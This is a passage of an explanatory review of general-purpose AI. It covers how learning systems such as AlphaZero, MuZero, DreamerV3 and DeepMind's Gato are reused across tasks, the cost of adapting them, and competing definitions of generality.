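# Reusing one AI system across many tasks, and the evidence on general-purpose learning

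## What it means to reuse a system, and what counts as reengineering

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task in many settings. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, apply the term to systems that produce text, images, audio or other data, and note that people often adapt them to particular fields. Older AI systems mostly did one job each. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. Many systems fall between Deep Blue and a system that takes on any job a user describes, and they differ mainly in how much work people must do each time the job changes.

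Nearly all the systems discussed here are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by running the network on data, measuring the error, adjusting the weights to reduce it, and repeating this many times. Pretraining is the first, broad round of training, on material such as web pages and books, before anyone has a particular job in mind. Fine-tuning continues the training on data from one particular job. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the network acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to take the actions that earn higher rewards. A zero-shot attempt is an attempt at a task the network has not been trained on or shown examples of. Researchers call a system trained for one task or one narrow field a specialist, and a system that does many different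 tasks with the same weights a generalist.

### Three degrees of reuse

A chess program, a robot arm and a chatbot each get a new job. The chess program has to play under changed rules. The arm, which has been stacking blocks, now has to stack shapes it has never handled. The chatbot, which has been answering customers' questions, now has to sort their complaints by urgency.

The crudest way to reuse the chess program is to keep its learning algorithm and discard its weights. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, did this with AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learns board games by playing against itself. They wanted to know what chess would be like under nine altered sets of rules, including one without castling and another in which pawns may move sideways. They trained a network from scratch for each set, using the same settings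 and a million training steps each time, even though a network trained on ordinary chess would presumably have had a head start at chess without castling.

The arm's owners can keep the weights and adjust them, which is called fine-tuning. Someone steers the arm through the new job a number of times, and training resumes on the recordings. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, DeepMind's 604-task network, which was built partly to test whether a general agent can learn further tasks with little extra data. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) divides fine-tuning into gathering and labelling data from the relevant field, choosing and adjusting the network's structure and its training objective, updating the weights, and evaluating the result, with further refinement if the result is poor.

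An operator may be able to adapt the chatbot without changing its weights, by writing an instruction (say, to mark as urgent anything that mentions a safety problem) and perhaps adding some sorted complaints as examples. This is called in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, has the standard names for its varieties: zero-shot with only an instruction, one-shot with one worked example added, and few-shot with a few. The method avoids the computation that fine-tuning uses to update weights, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Operators can also fine-tune chatbots, and some robots take instructions in plain language, so the pairing of machine and method here is only illustrative.

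Legg and Hutter (2007) write in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless "without significant human intervention". People had written Deep Blue's chess knowledge into its code, so people would have had to rewrite it. Reengineering in this sense begins when people redesign the system by giving it new code, a new network structure or a new objective. Supplying an existing system with data, practice or instructions doesn't count. By that standard, AlphaZero needed very little reengineering between variants, although it had to be completely retrained each time. The distinction is less clear for fine-tuning, which can involve a fair amount of redesign, since Laufer and colleagues' list includes adjusting the network's structure.

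### What a new job can require

The adaptation cost of a new task can have seven parts: data, a test of success, an interface, computing, a scaffold, evaluation and people's time. Data may take almost no human effort, as when AlphaZero generates its own games, or it may be the largest part. Reed and colleagues call demonstrations by people steering a robot "slow and costly to collect". The test of success supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, or at least a way to know when the task is done. Chess has a built-in test, because each game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. One of the nine variants changed only this test, by counting a forced stalemate as a win. Judging the urgency of a complaint has no built-in test, so somebody has to write one or label examples by hand.

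An interface connects the system to the job. For the arm, it carries camera images and joint positions in and motor commands out; for the chatbot, it provides access to the complaints. A new instruction can take very little computing, while retraining can take a lot. AlphaZero trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions each, or about four billion sampled positions for every change of rules. A scaffold is the software around a model, such as its prompts, tools, memory and checks, and it can considerably change what the model can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, observe that agents built on the same model may differ hugely depending on their environment and tools.

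Even a very straightforward case of reuse can require an expert's time for evaluation. Tomašev and colleagues had no baselines for their networks' strength at the new chess variants, so they worked with Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, to judge the play. They also thought some of the networks might improve with settings tuned to the variant, but they didn't tune them because it could be laborious and would not have changed their conclusions.

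Adaptation is also a substantial part of developing an AI system. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including refinement for specific tasks.

### Putting numbers on quality and cost

A game score, a count of stacked blocks and a percentage of correctly sorted complaints have no shared unit. A common fix is the normalised score:

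normalised score = (score − random) / (expert − random)

Here "random" is the score from acting at random and "expert" is the score of a chosen expert on the same task. If random play earns 200 points in a game and the expert earns 1,200, a system with 700 points has a normalised score of 500/1,000, or 50%. Reed and colleagues report Gato's results on simulated control tasks this way, with a specialist AI system as the expert for each task. A weak expert makes 100% easy to reach. A system scores above 100% if it beats the expert and below zero if it does worse than chance. A score of 50% doesn't necessarily mean the system is half as useful as the expert, since a robot arm that gets halfway to the expert's score at stacking may be of no use to a factory.

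Cost has a similarly simple starting point. Suppose a general system costs C0 once and then c per task, and a specialist costs Cs per task. For n tasks the general system costs C0 + c·n and the specialists cost Cs·n, so the general system is cheaper when

n > C0 / (Cs − c)

With C0 = 1,000, Cs = 20 and c = 2, in any unit of money, the threshold is 1,000/18, or about 55.6. The general system first becomes cheaper at 56 tasks, costing 1,112 against 1,120. If adaptation costs 10 per task instead of 2, the two routes cost the same at 100 tasks, and if it costs 20 or more, the general system is never cheaper.

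This rule's main omission is quality. If the general system does each task somewhat worse, and the shortfall costs its user L per task, the threshold becomes C0 / (Cs − c − L). With L = 10 the general system needs 126 tasks to come out ahead, and with L = 18 no number of tasks is enough. Laufer and colleagues include quality in their model. One firm pays to bring a general technology to some level of performance, a second firm pays to raise it further for a particular field, and revenue depends on the level reached. In their illustration, the first firm brings the technology to 21, the second raises it to 25, and they split revenue of 25 into 20 and 5. Firms therefore choose how much to spend on each field, whereas the break-even rule treats that spending as a constant. Some firms invest, some sell the technology without improving it, and some decline to bring it to their field.

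Other omissions affect the comparison in different ways. A large general model may cost more per use than a small specialist. Specialists can also share costs. Once AlphaZero existed, each further chess variant needed a training run but no new invention, which lowers Cs. A company that rents a finished general model doesn't pay C0 directly, though it presumably pays a share of it through the price.

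### Three definitions of generality

People also use "general" for a property of the system itself, and here the definitions part ways.

Legg and Hutter start from an informal statement: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and sends back actions, and an environment is whatever produces those observations and rewards. Their formal measure of an agent π is

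Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Deep Blue scores poorly because it earns a lot of reward in one complicated environment with a tiny weight and very little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

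Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. The weighting is also a problem because K depends on the "reference machine", in effect the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter play this down, arguing that switching machines changes K by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. But K is in an exponent, so a constant of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the measure as one of many possible weighted sums and describes the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial". The weighting also favours simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the others.

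Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to score. Enough built-in knowledge or enough training data can "buy" any level of it. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, and it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Schematically, each task contributes the expected value of

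(skill × generalisation) / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions over a stated range of tasks, with more weight on tasks of more value. Priors are the relevant information in the system before it trains on the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation is the extent to which the test demands something beyond what sufficed in training. A learner that needs three times the priors and experience for the same result gets a third of the credit. The terms rest on Kolmogorov complexity again, so exact calculation is out of reach here too. Chollet also ties the measure to tasks that matter to humans, and says outright that he disagrees with Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale.

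In their work on governing AI agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system's breadth from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 covers systems that can do nothing, level 1 is mastery of a single task, level 2 of a closely related set such as board games, level 3 of several domains that call on different cognitive abilities, level 4 of the majority of human cognitive domains, and level 5 of all of them. They put AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, at level 1, Waymo's self-driving car at level 2, and the language models ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3. The scale is easy to use but coarse. It sets no numerical threshold for mastering a domain and doesn't measure the resources needed to add one.

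AlphaZero's classification depends on the definition used and on what counts as "the system". A single trained network plays one game, which is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 1, whereas the algorithm, retrained for each board game, looks more like level 2. Chollet would grade the algorithm, because in his terms the trained network is only a "skill program", the output of the intelligent system that made it. The algorithm's grade would probably be poor, given how much practice each game takes. The definitions disagree more sharply about a pretrained chatbot. Its breadth puts it at a high level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Chollet's formula, however, places whatever the chatbot learned about a new job in pretraining among the priors, in the denominator, so the knowledge that makes it easy to move to that job lowers its score. Where the ability came from doesn't matter to an employer who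 only wants complaints sorted, and it doesn't enter Legg and Hutter's measure, which depends only on the reward an agent earns.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject both mathematical definitions as accounts of general intelligence. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible, partly because the No Free Lunch theorem says that no single algorithm works best on every problem, and partly because finite resources spread over endless tasks leave almost nothing for each. They call Chollet's inconsistent because he concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Neither objection seems decisive. The theorem, as Chollet explains, concerns an average that weights every possible problem equally, but Legg and Hutter weight problems very unequally. The objection to Chollet is mostly about his use of the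 word "general".

More usefully, they propose judging a system by how fast it adapts to new tasks, and over what range. Speed can be measured, and it is closely related to c in the break-even rule. But speeds are comparable only at equal quality. A learner that stops at half the expert's score after an hour has not beaten one that matches the expert after a day. Chollet therefore compares systems at a fixed skill level that all of them must be able to reach.

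## One learning algorithm, trained afresh for each task

When Tomašev and colleagues moved AlphaZero between chess variants, they kept the algorithm and trained new weights for each variant. Researchers have reused algorithms this way since at least 2013, and much of their work has been finding and removing choices in their programs that suited only one game.

### From Atari to board games and back

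Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from the pixels on the screen. Earlier programs had mostly relied on visual features that people designed by hand. The new program, DQN (for deep Q-network), takes in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and puts out one number for each joystick action. The number estimates how much reward the player will collect from then on if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. Training pulls each estimate towards

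r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The network learns partly from its own estimates for the next situation. This can fail badly when successive screens are nearly identical, so Mnih and colleagues stored the most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them.

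All seven games used the same network structure, algorithm and settings, with two adjustments. Because the scale of scores varies greatly between games, the researchers counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. This let them use one learning rate for all the games, but it removed the difference between large and small gains. The other adjustment was for Space Invaders. DQN normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but the lasers in Space Invaders blink at a rate that made them invisible on those frames, so for that game DQN chose an action on every third frame.

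After 10 million frames of training, DQN beat all earlier approaches on six of the games and a human expert on three. On the normalised scale, with the human as the expert, it scored about 560% at Breakout and under 6% at Seaquest, a submarine game. Mnih and colleagues attributed the worst results to those games' need for a strategy over long stretches of time. A few Atari games stayed difficult for years. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success in 57 games to 2020, with a system that added a meta-controller to manage learning in the different games.

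AlphaZero was also made by removing game-specific parts from an earlier system, AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. The rules of Go don't change if you rotate or reflect the board, and AlphaGo Zero used this to turn every training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, because pawns only move forward. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) therefore dropped this step in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and they also stopped tuning the search to one game.

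Only a network and a search remained. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search runs 800 simulations from the position, following moves that the network rates highly or that the search has seldom tried. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so training adjusts the network's move probabilities to match the search and its estimate to match the game's actual result. The improved network then plays the next games against itself.

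Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins and 8 losses, and a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. The only setting they varied across the three games was the amount of random noise that makes the program explore, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. But people also supplied the rules of each game, which the search used to work out which position follows from a move, when a game is over and who has won. The rules also shaped the network's input, which had 17 board-shaped layers for Go and 119 for chess, where it has to include castling rights and repeated positions. When the researchers replaced their structured encoding of chess and shogi moves with a flat list, training was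 slightly slower and the result almost identical.

Most tasks don't come with rules that a search can use. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules inside the search with three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, an array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the reward. The third predicts promising moves and the expected outcome from a hidden state. Their program, MuZero, searches through these hidden states. Training only requires the states to give accurate predictions of rewards, moves and outcomes up to five steps ahead, so they don't have to resemble a chessboard. MuZero still gets the legal moves for the actual position from the environment, but not for the positions it considers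 later in the search.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set a record on the standard set of 57 Atari games, with a median normalised score of 2,041%. Its settings differed between board games and Atari. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and it discounted future rewards only in Atari, by a factor of 0.997 per step. The error measure for rewards and values also differed, because Atari scores vary so much in scale. The researchers gave the network the last 100 positions in chess, so that it could predict draws, and the last 32 frames and the actions taken in Atari. So instead of writing rules, people chose settings, once for each family of games.

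### DreamerV3

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran their algorithm, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. They trained it separately for each task, so each task had its own weights.

DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. An encoder compresses the current image or sensor readings into a set of discrete codes. A second network keeps a memory, which it updates at each step using the codes and the latest action. A predictor uses only this memory to predict the next codes before the next image arrives. Other parts predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original image from the codes and the memory. The decoder is the main difference from MuZero, whose hidden states need to hold only information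 relevant to rewards, moves and outcomes. Hafner and colleagues tested the decoder's importance by blocking one training signal at a time from shaping the codes. Performance depended mostly on the signal from rebuilding the input, which requires no reward.

Two further networks, an actor and a critic, handle the choice of actions and learn entirely from imagined sequences. Each sequence starts from a real moment in the store of past experience. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the codes and reward that follow, and this repeats for 16 steps. The critic estimates the reward still to come after that. Training then makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions without any search, and the resulting experience goes into the store.

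None of this removes per-task tuning by itself. A network that has to predict rewards will learn very differently when they come in ones and when they come in tens of thousands. DreamerV3's basic remedy is a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns a reward of 1 into ln 2, or about 0.69, and a reward of 10,000 into ln 10,001, or about 9.21. The larger reward is now about 13 times the smaller one, instead of 10,000 times. For a network that starts out predicting zero, the squared error on the larger reward is about 177 times that on the smaller one, instead of 100 million times. A reward of −10,000 becomes −9.21, whereas an ordinary logarithm is undefined for negative numbers. DQN's clipping would have turned both positive rewards into 1, permanently losing the difference between them. Symlog has an exact inverse, so the program can recover the original reward.

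A factor of 177 is still large, and DreamerV3 goes further for rewards and long-run returns. The network spreads probability over a row of bins, spaced evenly on the symlog scale from −20 to 20, and its prediction is the weighted average of the bins' values. In a simplified version with bins at whole numbers on that scale, 10,000 would fall between bins worth 8,102 and 22,025, and the training target would put 86% of the probability on the lower bin and 14% on the upper. A reward of 1 would fall between bins worth 0 and 1.72, with 42% on the lower bin and 58% on the upper. In both cases the network learns to put probability on two neighbouring bins, and the bins' values don't affect the size of the correction.

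Return normalisation lets DreamerV3 use the same exploration bonus across tasks with different reward scales. The actor gets a small, fixed bonus for keeping its choices varied. Without normalisation, this bonus would have almost no effect in a game that awards thousands of points. DreamerV3 therefore divides returns by max(1, S), where S is a running estimate of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns. If S is 10,000, the gap shrinks to 1. If S is 0.5, the returns stay the same, because scaling them up when the agent has found hardly any reward would mostly amplify noise. Using percentiles keeps a few extreme episodes from setting the scale.

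Another device concerns the training term that makes codes easy to predict. Earlier world models needed a different weight on this term depending on how complicated the images were. DreamerV3 gives it a small fixed weight and switches it off once the prediction error is low enough. In tests on 14 tasks, removing this device hurt performance the most, followed by removing return normalisation and the bins. Each device was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others, as one would expect if each replaces a setting that people used to adjust for particular tasks.

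| Benchmark | Tasks | Experience per task | DreamerV3 against specialised methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million frames | Above MuZero, with a fraction of the computing |
| ProcGen (games with randomised levels) | 16 | 50 million frames | Above the best tuned methods |
| DMLab (three-dimensional mazes and similar) | 30 | 100 million frames | Above methods that had ten times the data |
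| Atari100k | 26 | 400,000 frames | Above all but EfficientZero |
| Simulated robots, from joint readings | 20 | 1 million steps | Level with the best |
| Simulated robots, from images | 20 | 1 million steps | Above the best |
| BSuite (small diagnostic tests) | 23 | Varies | Above the best |

The abstract slightly overstates the results when it says DreamerV3 outperforms specialised methods across all these tasks. DreamerV3 only ties on one robot benchmark, and EfficientZero still holds the record on Atari100k, although EfficientZero also resets levels early, which makes the two hard to compare. The broader result is still well supported, since most of the competing methods had settings tuned for the specific benchmark. The claim of "a single configuration" also needs qualifying, because Hafner and colleagues chose how often the program retrains on stored experience to suit each benchmark's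 budget, and they varied the number of copies of the environment running in parallel. Both choices have more to do with computing than with the content of any task.

The main demonstration was in Minecraft, a game set in an endless, randomly generated world of blocks. Getting a diamond takes a chain of 12 items, from a log to an iron pickaxe to the diamond itself. With its default settings and no human examples, DreamerV3 found diamonds in every training run, each taking nine days on one graphics processor. An earlier system that learned from recordings of human play had used 720 processors for nine days. The game's interface, however, needed a fair amount of work. In ordinary Minecraft, a player breaks a block by holding down the mouse button for hundreds of time steps. An untrained system choosing at random among 25 actions has about a 1 in 10^560 chance of doing this for 400 steps in a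 row, so the researchers followed earlier work and made blocks break within a few steps. They also reduced the controls to those 25 actions, some of which craft a whole item at once.

### Learning rules that people didn't write

People designed the update rules of DQN, MuZero and DreamerV3, but DeepMind has also used a program to find one, called DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025, *disco rl*). A second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the equation for updating an agent after each experience. It starts out random. Many agents learn at once, each in its own environment, and all of them use the meta-network to update themselves. The procedure then measures how well the agents do and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have made them do better. After many rounds, the meta-network is a working learning rule that researchers can use to train new agents in other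 environments.

Oh and colleagues discovered the Disco57 version of the rule using the 57 Atari games, then used it to train agents on ProcGen and DMLab, which had played no part in its discovery. For a second version, Disco103, they added those two benchmarks to the discovery set. They tested both versions on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). They report that the rule matches or beats the best existing methods on a number of benchmarks and gets stronger as the discovery set grows. They describe some of these tests as zero-shot, which is true only of the rule, since the agents still learned each environment from scratch.

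Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) made an earlier attempt in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They found a rule using only toy environments and applied it to Atari games, where it reached what they called "non-trivial performance". Five years later, a discovered rule was competing with the best rules people had designed.

Researchers in 2026 have used language models for the same search. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, evolved complete update rules as computer code, and barred several standard ingredients so that the search would find something new. The evolved rules were competitive with DQN and other established algorithms. However, reinforcement learning algorithms are very sensitive to their numerical settings, so each rule needed a further stage in which a language model proposed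 ranges for those settings. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) starts from three standard algorithms and has a language model rewrite their parts. Some of the evolved programs completed tasks on which the original algorithm failed, and some of the improvements carried over to other tasks.

Tuning settings for each domain is still the norm. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) compares a range of methods on simulated movement and manipulation, and most of them needed this tuning to make the comparison fair. Before the main experiment, testing each candidate setting took eight training runs per domain, four on each of two tasks. Testing ten candidates would take 80 runs for one method in one domain.

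### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues raised against Legg and Hutter's measure, can look like a proof that a general learning algorithm is impossible. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the version for search in 1997. Take a finite set of options and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any function f that gives each option a score. A search algorithm tries options one at a time, never repeating one, and may use the scores so far to decide what to try next. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any number of tries m, and any sequence d of m scores,

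Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where both sums run over every possible f. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores seen will therefore have the same average for both algorithms, even if one of them is a sophisticated optimiser and the other picks at random.

For example, with three options that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. Whichever two options an algorithm tries, it finds at least one 1 in six of the eight. A high score on the first option doesn't help it choose the second, because each untried option still scores 1 in half of the problems that remain possible.

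Suppose the options are in a row and the only problems that occur are the four in which scores never fall from left to right (000, 001, 011 and 111). A search that starts on the right finds a 1 on its first try in three of them, while a search that starts on the left does so in only one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which averages over all eight problems. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley later showed that the equality holds for a smaller set of problems exactly when shuffling any problem's scores among the options always gives a problem that is also in the set.

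Real tasks fail that condition badly. Think of the options as ways of playing Breakout and the scores as points. If you shuffled the points among the ways of playing, a strategy's score would be unrelated to the score of a nearly identical strategy. In the actual game similar strategies mostly score similarly, and an algorithm that learns by small adjustments depends on this. (DQN and DreamerV3 also see the screen as well as the score, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. But the same reasoning applies. If every continuation of a game were equally likely, a world model would have nothing to learn.)

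So the theorem leaves open how wide a family of real problems a single algorithm can serve. Silver and colleagues note that the rules of Go are the same all over the board and depend on neighbouring points, which suits the kind of network they used. Chess and shogi suit it less well, because some pieces can cross the whole board in one move and some rules change from rank to rank, but AlphaZero still beat the leading programs in both games. An algorithm can evidently work well even when its built-in assumptions fit the problem quite loosely. But such assumptions still limit which problems it can handle. MuZero's model treats the outcome of an action as certain, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say that their method doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

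### What each new task still demands

Nearly all the tasks in this line of work are also games or simulations that already came with a score and a way to start again.

A new task may not come with a score. Minecraft doesn't award points for progress towards a diamond, so Hafner and colleagues adopted the 12 milestones from an existing competition, gave each a reward of 1, and added small rewards and penalties for health. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls reward design an engineering problem in its own right and notes that a robot's reward may have to account for time, energy and safety as well as success.

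The program needs an environment where it can fail and start again thousands or millions of times. Even a simulation may need repairs first. The original Minecraft software ended an episode when the player broke the diamond ore, often before the player could pick up the diamond and collect the reward. The researchers discovered such faults by having people play. Training physical robots is much harder. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) point out in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that with a half-trained robot, someone has to ensure safety, reset the scene and supply rewards in real time.

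Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap designed Dreamer 4 to learn from recordings and practise only inside its world model. It was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft without ever playing the game during training, using ordinary mouse and keyboard actions. The task takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Training this way requires recordings of people playing instead of a resettable environment. The researchers also had to supply rewards for 20 separate tasks, taken from events logged in the recordings, and a fixed sequence of prompts to lead the agent from one task to the next.

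These systems also trained on far more experience than a person needs to learn a game. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. MuZero used 20 billion frames per game to set its Atari record, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. A version designed to use less data trained on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was 731% instead of 2,041%. The human expert in the DQN study had practised each game for about two hours.

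Computing has become less of an obstacle. AlphaZero used more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, while each DreamerV3 agent trained on a single graphics processor. But learning 56 Atari games does not help with the 57th, for which training starts again from random weights. In the break-even rule, c is therefore the cost of a full training run for every new task, however many came before. Hafner and colleagues mention a single world model shared across domains as a direction for future research.

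## One network trained on 604 tasks: DeepMind's Gato

DeepMind's Gato, published in May 2022, took a different approach from AlphaZero and DreamerV3. Reed and colleagues trained a single network on recordings of 604 tasks, and the same weights could then play Atari games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato is now mostly of historical interest. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 a general AI model could control real robot arms with no training on the tasks and succeed in 104 of 108 trials. But Gato was the first large test of one set of weights across text, images, games and robots, and much of the later work tries to fix its weaknesses.

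The 604 tasks consist of 596 control tasks, in which an agent acts step by step, and eight collections of text and images. The total depends a lot on what counts as a task, since 254 of the 604 are levels of the maze benchmark DMLab. Only one task uses a physical robot. Recordings of control tasks made up about 85% of the training mix.

### Turning everything into one sequence

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of items called tokens and predicts the next one. A language model's tokens are pieces of words, so Reed and colleagues needed rules for turning data other than text into tokens.

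Text becomes word pieces numbered from 0 to 31,999. A button press becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023. These ranges overlap, so the number 3 can mean a piece of text or a joystick action, and the network has to tell which from the context. Gato cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network turns each patch into a list of numbers that takes up one place in the sequence. Continuous quantities, such as joint angles, first go through a squashing function:

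F(x) = sign(x) · ln(100|x| + 1) / ln(100 · 256 + 1)

This serves much the same purpose as DreamerV3's symlog. It maps 1 to about 0.45 and 256 to exactly 1, and Gato clips anything larger. Gato then divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. Each time step consists of the observation's tokens, a separator and the action's tokens, and the next time step follows directly.

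In an Atari game with a picture of 80 by 64 pixels, each step takes up 22 tokens, with one for each of the picture's 20 patches, one for the separator and one for the joystick action. Gato's context window, the number of tokens it can process at once, is 1,024, so the window would hold about the last 46 steps of this game.

A robot step is longer and begins with pictures from the arm's two cameras, each 128 by 128 pixels, or 64 patches. The joint readings come next. A reading of 1.0 becomes 0.455 after squashing, falls in bin 744 and enters the sequence as token 32,744. Five action values follow the separator, four for how the hand should move and one for the gripper. Actions already lie between −1 and 1, so they are not squashed. A command of 0.3 falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665, which converts back to about 0.2998. The patches, separator and action alone take 134 tokens, so at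 most seven steps fit in the context window, about a third of a second at the robot's 20 steps per second.

### Training, prompting and acting

Training minimises the following loss:

L(θ) = −Σ_b Σ_l m(b, l) · log p_θ(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

θ stands for the weights, b runs over the sequences in a training batch, and l runs over the positions in each sequence. The term p_θ is the probability that the network assigned to the actual next token, s_l. A recorded joystick action adds 0.69 to the loss if the network assigned it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. The mask m is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so Gato takes images and joint angles as input but doesn't have to predict them. In the Atari example, only one of the 22 tokens counts toward the loss.

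The formula includes no reward, so on control tasks the network learns to imitate whatever the recorded agent did in each situation. Reed and colleagues therefore kept only recordings that earned at least 80% of the expert's return. They trained the network for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, which took about four days.

Many tasks share the same simulated arm and the same kind of observations, so the first picture may not show whether the job is to open a drawer or press a button. Because imitation alone doesn't resolve this, Reed and colleagues began a quarter of the training sequences with a prompt taken from another recording of the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the recording and showed the finished result. To set Gato a task after training, they gave it the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. A program then added the current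 observation, and Gato picked the action one token at a time, with each choice depending on the ones before. The program converted the tokens back into a button press or a set of motor commands, carried out the action, added the new observation and repeated the process.

The researchers had to modify this loop for the physical robot, which runs in real time and allows 0.05 seconds per step. They cut the context length to 1 and changed the training so that Gato could produce all the action tokens at once. Gato still exceeded the time limit by about 0.01 seconds.

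### What the single network could do

Gato scored above 50% of the expert's level on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. Its average was 93.2% of the expert score on BabyAI (a set of grid worlds with written instructions), 87.0% on Meta-World's simulated robot arm, 63.6% on a suite of simulated bodies and 30.9% on Atari. The Atari figure is low partly because the experts were very strong. Gato still matched or beat the average human score in 23 of 51 Atari games, and got more than twice that score in 11 of them.

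On the real robot, Gato succeeded 50.2% of the time at stacking shapes that were absent from its training data, against 49% for an earlier network made specifically for stacking. In this case, handling hundreds of other tasks did not visibly worsen the robot's performance. Gato was much weaker at conversation, and Reed and colleagues describe its replies as often superficial or factually wrong.

They also trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, and it beat the average human in 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. In the other seven games, the agents that supplied the recordings were below human level themselves. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, since the same structure could learn the games when it had nothing else to learn. That is plausible, but the Atari network devoted all its training to Atari as well as all its capacity, while most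 of Gato's training batches came from elsewhere. More training on the games might have closed some of the gap without a larger network.

### Four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks makes a new one easier to learn. The question matters because if Gato had only stored its teachers' behaviour, the original agents and a program to pick the right one would have done the same job, usually better. The researchers kept four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned Gato on limited numbers of demonstrations of each. To save computing, they used a smaller version with 364 million weights instead of the full 1.2 billion. They compared four starting points: pretraining on all the data, only on data from the task's own domain, only on text and images, and no pretraining.

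The first task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. Pretraining on all the data worked best, and pretraining on data from the task's own domain worked nearly as well. Pretraining on text and images alone didn't help, which is unsurprising because the task's observations are just a few numbers.

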